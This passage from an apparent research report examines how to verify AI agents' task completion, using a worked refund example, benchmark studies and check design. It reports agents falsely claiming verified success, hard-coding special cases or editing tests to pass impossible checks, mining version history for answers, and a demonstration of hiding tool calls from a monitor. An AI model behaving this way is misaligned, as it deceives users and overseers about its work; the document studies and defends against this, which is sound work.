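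Newer models still do this on harder work. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read all 45 runs that the model Kimi K3, using one particular scaffold, failed on a set of 63 difficult command-line tasks. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of those runs, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed something other than its own work, such as a fault in its test program. The benchmark's grader failed each of the three on the item that the agent had dismissed.

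### Judges that read the trace

A developer could ask a second language model to read each trace and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model gave a verdict and a confidence level, which together make a score for how suspicious the run looks.

The measure of a judge's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one false success and one true success at random. The AUROC is the probability that the judge gives the false success the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

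$$\text{AUROC} = P(X_{\text{false}} > X_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(X_{\text{false}} = X_{\text{true}}).$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score across the study's five judges and several prompts was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, when Advani removed the agent's last message. The same model scored 0.632 when it had the whole conversation and the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. It could in principle have found what was missing by comparing that list with the tool calls. All five judges are old models now, so a current one might make much better use of the list.

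The judges did even worse at comparing false successes with honest failures. Both are failures, so a judge that ignored how the agent described its work should score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually found the agent that admitted failure more suspicious. A shop that relied on them would tend to hear about customers who already knew of the problem and miss customers like the one in trace D.

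A much simpler classifier did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the trace and learns from labelled examples which of them go with false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, but its performance depends on the vocabulary of the domain. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC was only about 0.69. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain to get back to around 0.8.

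The classifier's score of 0.83 may partly reflect how Advani labelled the runs. The program found false successes by searching for phrases like "has been", so every one contains such a phrase, while a true success can end in any words. Advani tested for this by hiding the 30 most influential words and phrases from the classifier, which made almost no difference, and by training it without the last message, which lowered its score only slightly. These results are reassuring, but in at least the first test, the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could also have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

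Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If reviewers read the most suspicious 10% of runs, they find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the judge. These two figures aren't comparable. Let $f$ be the share of runs that reviewers read, $p$ the share of those that are false successes, $r$ the share of all false successes that they find, and $\pi$ the share of false successes in the whole set. Then $fp = r\pi$, since both sides give the false successes found as a share of all runs. Solving for $\pi$ gives

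$$\pi_{\text{classifier}} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.72} \approx 7\%, \qquad \pi_{\text{judge}} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.13} \approx 45\%.$$

So the judge's figures must come from a set in which nearly half the runs were false successes. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of such a set would find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of runs, so comparing the AUROCs, 0.83 against 0.64, is fairer.

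Half of the runs the classifier flags at this level are false alarms. Advani recommends the classifier only for choosing which runs a person should look at, and suggests checking the state directly where more is at stake.

### Robots that stop without looking

The same problem appears in tasks where an agent handles objects on a table. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents control robot arms in 30 simulated tasks, such as building a domino run or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agent decides when it has finished, and a separate program uses the simulator's logs to check whether it reached the goal.

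| | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |

The agents could often have seen that they had failed. Bai and colleagues gave a judge with no memory of the episode only the final camera images that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model as the agent, so an inability to interpret the images can't explain most of the agent's mistakes. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims that way.

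This judge seems far better than the ones that read customer-service traces, perhaps because it checked the result instead of an account of it. But the difference may also be due to its being a newer model working on a different kind of task. A judge also has to accept successful runs, and catching false claims doesn't show that it does, since a judge that rejected every run would catch them all.

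Bai and colleagues then tried checking single actions, using a program to test whether each grasp or placement had worked. Its results matched human labels 88.6% of the time. In one version the program only reported failures to the agent, and in another it also retried the failed action automatically. Each version ran for 60 episodes.

| | Tasks completed | Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim |
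|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Report failed actions | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Report and retry | 66.7% | 75.0% |

The number of false claims hardly changed, even though the last column seems to show steady improvement. With 60 episodes, the percentages work out to 14 of 16 failures, 13 of 16, and 15 of 20.

In one run on a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them and declared the task complete. Each domino can stand where the arm put it and still be too far from the next one to knock it over. Checking each placement separately would miss this problem, because the spacing depends on where the other dominoes are. Similarly, in the shop, a cancel call and a refund call can both succeed even though the refund is for a different order.

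### The postconditions of one refund

To check the whole task, the developer has to write down what the final state should be. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines a postcondition as a function that takes the state after an action and returns 1 if all the expected effects are fully and correctly present, and 0 otherwise.

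The refund for order A17 needs a function of this kind with several clauses. Let $s_0$ be the database before the run, $s$ the database after it, and $R$ the set of refund records for A17 in $s$. Let $W$ be the set of database entries that the task allows the agent to change. The run succeeds if

$$
\begin{aligned}
& \text{status}(\text{A17}) = \text{cancelled} \\
\land\;\; & |R| = 1 \\
\land\;\; & \forall r \in R:\ \text{amount}(r) = 120 \\
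\land\;\; & \forall r \in R:\ \text{card}(r) = \text{the card she paid with} \\
\land\;\; & \text{the agent told her about the cancellation and the refund} \\
\land\;\; & \forall x \notin W:\ s(x) = s_0(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The table shows which failed traces break each clause, assuming that in traces C, D and E the agent tells the customer that $120 is going back to her card.

| Clause | Traces that break it | Another mistake that breaks it |
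|---|---|---|
| A17 is cancelled | B | Refunding the order but leaving it open |
| A17 has exactly one refund | B, D | Refunding $120 twice |
| Every refund for A17 is for $120 | C, E | Refunding $130 |
| Every refund for A17 goes to the card she paid with | none | Refunding to an old card on her account |
| The agent told her | B | Finishing the job and ending the chat in silence |
| Nothing else has changed | none | Cancelling A18 as well |

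The clause about the amount holds vacuously in traces B and D, because they contain no refund whose amount could be wrong. A check with only that clause would pass an agent that never issued a refund, so the check also needs the clause requiring exactly one refund.

The fifth clause is about the conversation rather than the database, so it is the only one that a reader could check from the conversation alone. Traces C, D and E all satisfy it because the agent told the customer what the clause requires, even though what it said was false. The clause is still worth having, since a customer who hears nothing may write again or dispute the charge with her bank.

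All six clauses hold in trace F, where the agent never identified the customer, so the shop still needs its rules.

### Nothing else has changed

The last clause is the frame condition, and it takes more thought than the others because the developer has to decide what belongs in $W$. Cancelling an order may put the goods back into stock, and a refund lowers the shop's account balance. If $W$ leaves out the stock and balance entries, even trace A fails. But if $W$ includes everything in this customer's account, an agent that also cancels A18 passes.

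τ-bench avoids this work by comparing the final database with a complete target, so that any unexpected difference counts against the agent. That is possible because nobody else uses the simulated shop. In a real one, other customers place orders while the conversation is going on, and a comparison of the database before and after would blame the agent for all of them. The developer can instead look at the log of writes that came from the agent's own tool calls, and require that each of them falls within $W$. This misses indirect effects, such as a cancellation that causes some other program to delete the customer's discount.

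The check must also handle requests that the agent should refuse. If A17 has already left the warehouse and the shop's policy forbids cancelling it, a good agent leaves the order open, and three of the six clauses fail. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) uses two separate scores for this. One records whether the agent reached the state the user requested. The other records whether the run was correct, and a refusal counts as correct where the policy requires one. An unintended or duplicate effect makes a run incorrect even if the agent reached the requested state.

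### Checks that leave something out

The check from the beginning, which tests only whether a refund record exists, passes traces C and E. Mansoor and colleagues warn against this kind of check. In one of their simulated tasks, the agent has to record an invoice, and a fault sometimes creates the table row with some of its contents missing. A test for the row's existence would still pass, so their postcondition also compares the invoice number and the amount.

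The paper's other task shows how easily a postcondition can omit a requirement. The agent must create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. The postcondition printed in the paper checks the customer's status and whether the record has an activation time, but it doesn't check the message.

The results suggest that this mattered. In the setting with the most faults, an agent that checked the state before retrying a failed call succeeded in all 25 runs, yet 20% of them contained a duplicated effect. A second welcome message would have passed the printed test, though the duplicates may have been something other than messages. In a separate experiment on the same task, the success rate and the duplicate rate add up to about 100% for each of three agents, as they would if a duplicate counted as a failure. So the paper may have used "success" to mean two different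 things.

### Effects that arrive late or only in part

A check that reads the right fields can still be wrong because of when it reads them. Mansoor and colleagues describe four ways in which a tool's reply and its real effect can come apart:

1. The tool carries out the action, but its reply never arrives.
2. The action has gone through, but a read of the database doesn't show it yet.
3. Only some of the action's effects have happened.
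4. Someone else has changed the record since the agent last looked at it, so the action fails.

For this reason their check can return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false". After an unclear reply, the agent waits and runs the check. It stops if the result is "true", retries the action if it is "false", and waits and checks again if it is "unknown". Repeating the check does no harm because it only reads the state and doesn't change it.

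The difficulty is to know when "false" is safe to return. After a refund call times out, there are three possibilities.

| What happened to the request | Refunds now | Refunds an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| It got lost | 0 | 0 |
| It is still on its way | 0 | 1 |
| It went through | 1 | 1 |

If an up-to-date read shows no refund, that rules out only the last row. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents duplicated actions this way even though they had checked before retrying.

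Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, build their definition of completion on this kind of table. Their system keeps the set $B$ of all states that are compatible with what the agent has done and seen so far. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, it works out where every state in $B$ would lead and discards those that would have produced a different observation:

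$$B' = \{\, f(s, a) : s \in B,\ \text{obs}(s, a) = o \,\}.$$

Here $f$ gives the state that follows from $s$ when the agent takes action $a$. The system certifies completion only if the goal holds in every state that remains in $B$. The goal must also still hold after every effect that a service has accepted but not yet carried out. For example, if the agent had earlier asked the payment company to reverse the refund, the database might show one refund now and none an hour later. Zhu and colleagues' system would not certify completion in that case, even though a check of the present state would pass.

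What the agent can achieve under this standard depends on the payment company's guarantees. If every request is guaranteed to settle within ten minutes, the agent can wait that long, check again, and either count the refund as done or safely resend the request. An idempotency key makes resending safe in all three rows, but the agent can't tell from the key which row applies.

Zhu and colleagues tested their system in simulation with two small language models, running each on the same 29 hidden situations. When the models received only the evidence, they reached certified completion in 9 of 58 cases. When a planning program also recommended the next action, they reached it in 30 of 58. The planner had a list of every possible outcome and delay in advance, which a real shop wouldn't have.

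Even so, 28 of the 58 cases ended without a certificate. Some of these runs may have reached the goal without enough evidence to prove it. Zhu and colleagues keep these cases, and those the agent hands to a person, separate from completed ones. A shop that adopted this standard would have to tell some customers that it didn't yet know whether their refund had gone through, including some whose money was already on its way.

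### Whether a check corrects the report

Wang ran a controlled test of how an agent's final report changes when the agent can check the state. The test used simulated tools that sometimes reported success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when it had. Each pair of runs had the same task, starting state, fault and model, but only in one run could the agent get reliable evidence about whether the postcondition held.

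Access to this evidence cut the rate of incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 pairs (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5). The effect differed greatly between the three models.

| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it. According to Wang, it gained nothing because its reports were already cautious enough to avoid these mistakes. Adding a check may therefore change little in a cautious model's reports. Developers still have another reason to add one, since a careful message such as "I can't confirm that your refund went through" leaves the customer without an answer.

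In a smaller test, the tool carried out only part of what the agent requested, but its reply overstated the result. With evidence about the real state, the share of correct final claims rose by 51.9 percentage points over 27 pairs. The interval is wide, from 25.9 to 77.8 points.

Wang injected these faults on purpose, so the figures measure how much a check helps when a tool's reply is misleading, not how often such replies occur. In trace D, the agent never made the refund call, and no tool gave a misleading reply. A check would reveal the missing refund there too, and the agent, or software that refused to accept the run as finished, could then act before the customer left.

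Wang points out that a better model would still need such evidence. If two situations look identical to the agent but require different actions, such as a lost request and a slow one, the agent can only guess until it gets new evidence or a tool that makes the same action safe in both.

### State that no one can read and goals that no one has stated

The six clauses describe the shop's own records. The customer wants money in her bank account, which the shop can't see. Her bank might reject the refund because she has closed the card. The developer has to settle for checking something the shop can read, such as a confirmation from the payment company, which shows only that the company accepted the refund.

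Physical states can also be hard to read. One of Bai and colleagues' tasks is to fold a T-shirt, and a two-centimetre error covers only about eight pixels in the image from the robot's main camera. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether the postcondition holds when the state is a picture or text. This check has the same weakness as any other judge, but a judge given an image of the shirt has better evidence than one given the agent's description of it.

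Some goals are hard to state. A tool call doesn't contain its own postcondition, as Mansoor and colleagues point out, so an engineer has to supply one for each kind of task. A benchmark's designers know in advance that the customer wants A17 cancelled. A real shop learns this during the conversation, and the customer may begin with "Can you sort out my order?" or change her mind halfway through. For common requests, the shop can prepare the six clauses as a template with blanks for the order and the amount. But if the agent fills in the blanks and has misunderstood which order she means, it will write A18 into the template, cancel A18 and pass the check.

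Li and colleagues describe an agent that failed in much this way. It had to design a small game console whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. It didn't have the image, so it built its own software model of the console and compared the design with that. After real repairs had removed most of the differences, it compared frame 40 of the design's output with frame 60 of its model, found no difference and took this as proof that the output was exact. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

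Before the run ended, the scaffold prompted the agent to recheck all the requirements. The agent spent seven more turns doing so, but it used the same comparison and reported the same result. This reminder appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 tasks and didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs the researchers read. In a different scaffold, the same model also had to build its own test for the console, but it kept working until it had removed the remaining defect, and it passed.

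## How an outcome check can pass without success

Trace E, which includes a $0 refund, follows the shop's four rules and passes the lazy outcome check. A shop that relied on these two results would count the run as a compliant success, even though the customer never got her $120.

### From the request to the check

The check is two steps away from what the customer wants, and something can get lost at each step.

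| Level | For order A17 |
|---|---|
| Task | The customer gets her $120 back |
| Postcondition | The database contains exactly one refund for A17, of $120 |
| Check | The database contains a refund record for A17 |

Let $T$ be the set of runs that achieve the task and $O$ the set of runs that pass the check. As before, $G$ is the set of runs that satisfy the postconditions. A false pass is a run in $O$ but not in $T$. Trace E is a false pass because the developer wrote a good postcondition but tested only part of it, so the run is in $O$ but not in $G$. The check would catch this error if it also compared the amount. Even then, if her bank rejects a correct refund, the run is in $O$ and $G$ but not in $T$.

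Checks can also reject good work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes a database question about the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, but the benchmark compares the result with a single stored answer. Making a check stricter removes false passes but often adds errors like this.

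### Accident, an empty check or gaming

The $0 refund could be an accident, perhaps because the agent left the amount blank and the refund tool filled in a zero. To call a false pass accidental, a reviewer needs a more thorough test that the result fails, and a trace in which the agent seems to be working on the task. The same audit gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. An agent had to make a charting package handle missing data when fitting a curve. The agent's patch removes missing $x$ and $y$ values separately, and stops with an error if the two lists then differ in length. The benchmark's test deletes $x$ and $y$ from the same points, so the lists always have equal lengths and the patch passes. According to the audit, agents can pass about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset, without fixing the bug.

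A check is empty for a given task if a run that does nothing passes it. A developer can test for this by running the check on the untouched database, without an agent. The shop's lazy check is not empty for A17, because the order has no refund record at the start. If a customer asks for money the shop doesn't owe her, a check that the database hasn't changed would be empty.

In gaming, the agent sets out to satisfy the check itself. Suppose the agent read the shop's test code, saw that any refund record would pass, and created one for $0. The database would look the same as it does after the accident, so evidence of gaming has to come from the trace. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) require proof of three things before they call a pass a violation: a concrete way around the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection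 to the grade. If any of these is unproven, a pass that doesn't reflect a real solution counts only as "unearned".

Intent is difficult to judge. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt to exploit the grader only if the agent's commands show that purpose, for example by editing the program that collects the results. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models. People disagree even when the criteria are clear. Two researchers in Luo's team separately sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations. They agreed on 31, and the same person was harsher in all eight disagreements.

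*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids most of this judgement by planting a loophole in each of 89 command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. The method does not detect the use of other loopholes.

### The agent that returns at once

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which the 2025 audit introduced, recommends that every benchmark publish the score of a trivial agent. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 38%, higher than the 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o achieved.

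The trivial agent passes tasks in which the right response is to refuse, for example because a ticket is non-refundable. If such a task also requires no particular text in the reply, the benchmark has nothing else to check. The trivial agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% for every $k$, while the score of an agent that varies from run to run falls as $k$ grows.

The audit also tried a spamming agent, which answers by printing all the data it has. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, while an agent that does nothing passes 6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes come from tasks in which the database should not change but the reply must contain some short text, such as "4". The benchmark checks only whether that text appears somewhere in the reply, so printing everything can pass. In the shop, this agent would at least break the fourth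 rule, because its printout would include other customers' records.

Sierra has since revised the tasks, but it is unclear how much of this loophole remains. When the company released τ³-bench, Barres and colleagues reported that they had removed wrong expected actions and ambiguities from the older domains and tightened the evaluation criteria, but they did not mention agents that do nothing. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) notes that release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench uses a language model to judge statements about the conversation in retail tasks, which could catch an agent that gives no answer. It lists no such addition for the airline tasks, where the problem was worse. The cleaned airline set described on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks and drops others for defects such as wrong answer keys and unclear instructions. None of these sources gives a new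 score for an agent that does nothing.

No check of the database's final state can distinguish an agent that looks up the ticket and explains the refusal from one that hangs up, because both leave the database unchanged. To tell them apart, the developer has to look in the trace for a lookup of the right ticket before the refusal, and for the right reason in the reply to the customer. A program can find the lookup, but checking the reason usually requires a human reader or a language model.

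The check needs both pieces of evidence. An agent that opens every reservation and then refuses everybody would pass the first test, and one that guesses "your ticket is non-refundable" would sometimes pass the second. As a further safeguard, *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task in which the agent should act with one in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. A program searches the trace for calls that commit the agent to the action, and a language model grades the final reply. An agent that always refuses fails the task that requires action in every pair, so it scores zero on complete pairs.

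### Tests that no correct program can pass

On ordinary tasks, it takes investigation to tell whether an agent passed the tests by solving the problem or by gaming them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by using tasks that no agent can pass honestly. It takes bug repairs from SWE-bench and short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. In one puzzle, the correct result for a certain input is 2, but the changed test requires 3. One version of each task has a single wrong value like this, and a "conflicting" version requires two different results for the same input. The instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so any program that passes has violated the specification.

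For the bug repairs, the researchers also ran the changed tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired program, and dropped any task in which either passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one wrong value and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests. Others changed how their program compared values, made it behave differently on repeated calls, or had it detect a test and return the expected answer.

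A pass on these tasks proves that the program is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the model gamed the test. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a faulty test and defended the result as backward compatibility, which means keeping older uses of the software working. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, repeated the experiment on the puzzles with three current Claude models.

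| Model | Passed with one wrong value | Passed with conflicting tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 |

Sonnet 5.5's overall rate is 21.7%, which is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9% because Ghosh's agents had tools and fewer attempts. The middle model of the family cheated most, so stronger models did not always cheat more.

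The study collected 55 passes on impossible tasks, including some from further runs in which the agent knew that an AI reviewer would read its transcript. In all 55, the agent had added a special case to its program to fit the faulty test. In 16 of them, it wrote the special case into its first draft, before running any test, so this was often not a last resort.

Ghosh then asked each model for a final report, and all 55 reports named the special case. Before that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it in any of their 52 runs. They mostly wrote no visible text at all, so they may have left it out more from habit than to conceal it. A developer who looked only at the test results would still have missed the special case, but could have learned of it by asking.

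Gaming also happens on tasks that agents can solve honestly. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs from five ordinary benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, they found at least one violation in 71 of the 104 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed, and in 36 of 49 for Claude Fable 5. Many of the agents had found the reference solution in the project's version history. The newer GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 96 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 had violations in 4 of 36. Access to the version history and the internet differed between the older and newer models' runs, so the decline may not be due to the models alone.

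### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can leave evaluators unsure how capable a model is. In a June post, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

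| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

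METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the right score for someone who wants the task done. But this may understate what the model can do, because a run in which the agent cheated contains little evidence about whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success can overstate the model's ability. METR considers none of the three numbers robust, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

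### Adding a rule against the known exploit

Adding a rule such as "do not edit the tests" does not always stop an agent from passing the check with a wrong program. In *ImpossibleBench*, all four prompts for the conflicting puzzles contain that rule in capital letters. With either of the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the tasks. The agents had no tools in this set-up and could not edit the test files, so they kept the rule, but every program that passed was wrong.

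Ghosh's agents had access to the tests, but none of the 55 passing runs left an edited test behind, so the rule would not have stopped any of them. It has more effect on a model that relies on editing tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the impossible repairs mainly that way, so making the tests read-only worked well against it. Other models could still pass by writing special cases.

A broader rule can work much better, at least as an instruction. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code to pass. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3's was still 33%. In Ghosh's study, asking Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests cut its passes from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. Adding only "This session is recorded." instead cut them to 6. Neither sentence reduced its success on the normal tasks.

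These results are encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt depends on the agent's cooperation. A monitor can enforce "no special cases" only if it can recognise a special case. Ghosh wrote fixed rules for detecting cheating, which together flagged 27 of the 55 runs. One rule searched the program for values copied from the tests. It missed special cases such as returning zero when the input is zero, which is also normal in a legitimate program.

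For rules to close the gap completely, every run that follows them and passes the check would have to be a success:

$$C \cap O \subseteq T.$$

A new prohibition is meant to remove from $C$ the runs that use one known exploit, but even this can fail. In one repair, Luo and colleagues blocked the route that an agent had used to reach a protected answer. Replaying the agent's old commands no longer worked, but the answer was still available by another route. They now accept a repair only after new runs of the agent also fail to find the answer.

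There may be many ways to pass a check without completing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a test in which three leading models were explicitly told to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks. Without seeing the checks' code, they succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and often found several different exploits for the same one. Because the models were trying to cheat, the 22% is an estimate of how many tasks are vulnerable, not of how often agents cheat in normal use.

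### Hidden tests, independent checks and human review

An agent that can't see the tests has a much harder time writing a program that fits only them. When *ImpossibleBench* hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible repairs fell close to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to tolerate unexpected tests. But agents also completed fewer normal repairs when they couldn't see the tests. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided that loss.

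Hidden tests can leak if the agent gets feedback. In the METR evaluation, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Ghosh reduced this risk by running the hidden tests on a copy of the agent's work after the agent had stopped, but this also meant the agent couldn't use the results to fix honest mistakes. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on normal repairs from 80% to 83%, and the rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

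Hiding a check from the agent doesn't prevent accidental passes or fix an empty check. Even if the agent in trace E had never seen the shop's check, its $0 refund would still pass.

Another measure is to let agents end a task by asking for human help when the tests seem wrong. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on the conflicting repairs, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on the normal tasks. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Somebody also has to answer the requests, and an agent may hand over work that it could have done.

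In the game-console task from *Finding the Right Fit*, the agent compared its work with its own faulty model. Checks written independently of the agent avoid this problem, but they can still be too weak. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, tested each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. In the 2025 audit, a language model suggested harder tests and people verified them. The audit found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Human verification takes the most effort, but skipping it is risky because a wrong test rejects good work. One of Ghosh's supposedly normal puzzles had a test that contradicted the puzzle's specification.

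Requiring a run to pass several checks can only reduce the number of false passes, but it adds false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of good runs, together they reject

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.$$

The checks also need to miss different cases. Ghosh had a language model judge each run, and it caught all 55 special cases, so the fixed rules, which caught 27, added nothing. On the longer repair tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, older judges caught only 42% to 65% of cases, which leaves more for a second check to find.

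Giving a judge better evidence can be more useful than adding another judge. In a scripted demonstration, a simple keyword program stood in for the judge. Ghosh altered the transcript stored on the agent's side, which hid two tool calls from the program, but a signed log outside the agent's reach still contained them.

Human reviewers can catch problems that nobody wrote a check for. Anyone who opened the refund in trace E would notice the amount. But reading every run takes too long, and a random sample mainly helps to estimate how common false passes are. If 1% of passes are false, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. Even a clean sample doesn't rule out false passes. In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh found no hidden failures in 36 runs, which shows only that the true rate is probably below about 8%.

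*OWE-Bench* combines the two approaches. Language models read every run, and people check each reported exploit against the commands, the instructions and the grader. This takes far less human time than reading everything, and it protects agents from false accusations. No person sees a false pass that the models overlook unless reviewers also read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

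## Combining rule checks with outcome checks

Even a perfect outcome check would pass trace F, in which the customer gets her $120 although the agent never verified her identity. Every run therefore needs two separate verdicts, one on whether the agent followed the rules and one on whether the postconditions hold at the end.

### Four kinds of run

| | Postconditions hold | Postconditions don't hold |
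|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | Clean success: A | Compliant failure: B, C, D, E |
| A rule broken | Corrupt success: F | Violating failure: none of the six |

A run in which the agent skipped the identity check and then refunded $12 would be a violating failure. A rule monitor separates the top row from the bottom, and an outcome check separates the left column from the right. A weak outcome check puts runs in the wrong column, as the lazy check would with C and E.

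### Corrupt success

The shop could have its software log each identity check in the database, then test for the log entry at the end of the run. That test would catch trace F, but it is still a rule check, and by the time it runs the agent may already have read a customer's address to a stranger.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often successful runs on τ-bench hide a violation. They ran three models four times on each task. GPT-5, one of the three, also acted as the judge. It read the policy, the reference solution and the full transcript, and graded six things:

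- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered her questions

A run counted as a clean success only if it passed the benchmark and all six.

| Model and tasks | Success | Clean success | Share of successes with a violation |
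|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter count changes which model looks better. Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail success but falls well behind it on clean success. The stricter count also lowers GPT-5's probability of succeeding in all four runs of a retail task from 58% to 24%.

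In the airline runs, only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, were actions against the policy. Many of the others were false statements, such as describing a rule that doesn't exist. A monitor that checks only tool calls would not catch these.

The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of cases. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check doesn't show how many violations it missed. The judge also graded runs by its own model, along with those of the other two models.

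### Why two separate rates are not enough

Suppose a developer reports that an agent kept the rules in 90% of its runs and succeeded in 70%. The share of runs in which it did both could be anything from 60% to 70%. In 100 runs, the two extremes look like this:

| | Clean success | Corrupt success | Compliant failure | Violating failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 violations in successful runs | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
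| All 10 violations in failed runs | 70 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Let $c$ be the compliance rate, $s$ the success rate and $j$ the joint success rate, which is the share of runs that are both compliant and successful. Then

$$\max(0,\; c+s-1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(c, s).$$

The upper limit holds because the clean successes are part of both groups. The lower limit is the worst case, in which all the runs that broke a rule, a share $1-c$, still succeeded. This leaves a share $s-(1-c)$ of runs that were clean successes.

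The same reasoning narrows down how many of the successes on τ-bench involved a forbidden action. Mistral-Large-3's actions broke the policy in 50% of its retail runs, and it succeeded in 68%. It must therefore have both broken the policy and succeeded in at least 18% of runs, which is about a quarter of its successes. GPT-5's actions broke the policy in only 9% of its retail runs, so at most 11% of its successes involved a forbidden action. More than half of its corrupt retail successes must have had only other faults, such as a false statement.

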